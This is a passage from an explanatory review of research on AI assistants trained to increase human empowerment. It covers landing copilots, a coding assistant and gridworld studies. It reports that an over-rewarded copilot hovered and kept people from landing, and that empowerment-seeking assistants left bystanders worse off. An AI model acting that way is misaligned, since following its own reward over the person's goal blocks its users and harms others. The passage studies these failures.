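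Du and colleagues then had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with an automatic copilot that didn't know the landing site. One copilot learned from the result of each landing, and another also received a bonus for a rough measure of empowerment. People landed successfully 17% of the time with the first and 33% with the second. The bonus taught the copilot to keep the craft slow and stable, which is useful wherever the site is. But if the bonus was too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the person from landing.

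The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses a language model to judge which code is predictable enough to suggest. Eighteen programmers preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but the programmers accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted less of what they accepted. An assistant can therefore be more useful by leaving the uncertain parts to the person, at least when much of the work is routine.

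Empowering one person can harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes and learned to increase the user's empowerment. In 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the setup, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant. The result depended on both the assistant's objective and the layout, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. An assistant that infers the user's goal can also harm bystanders if its reward ignores them.

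Empowerment is also a poor measure of whether people can get what they want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that the standard measure ignores the limits of human rationality. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) cites an example in which a program scrambles the keys a person uses to steer. Each key still leads to a different place, so the one-step measure doesn't change, but the person keeps going the wrong way. Detecting this requires some model of which key a person would press to get where they want to go.
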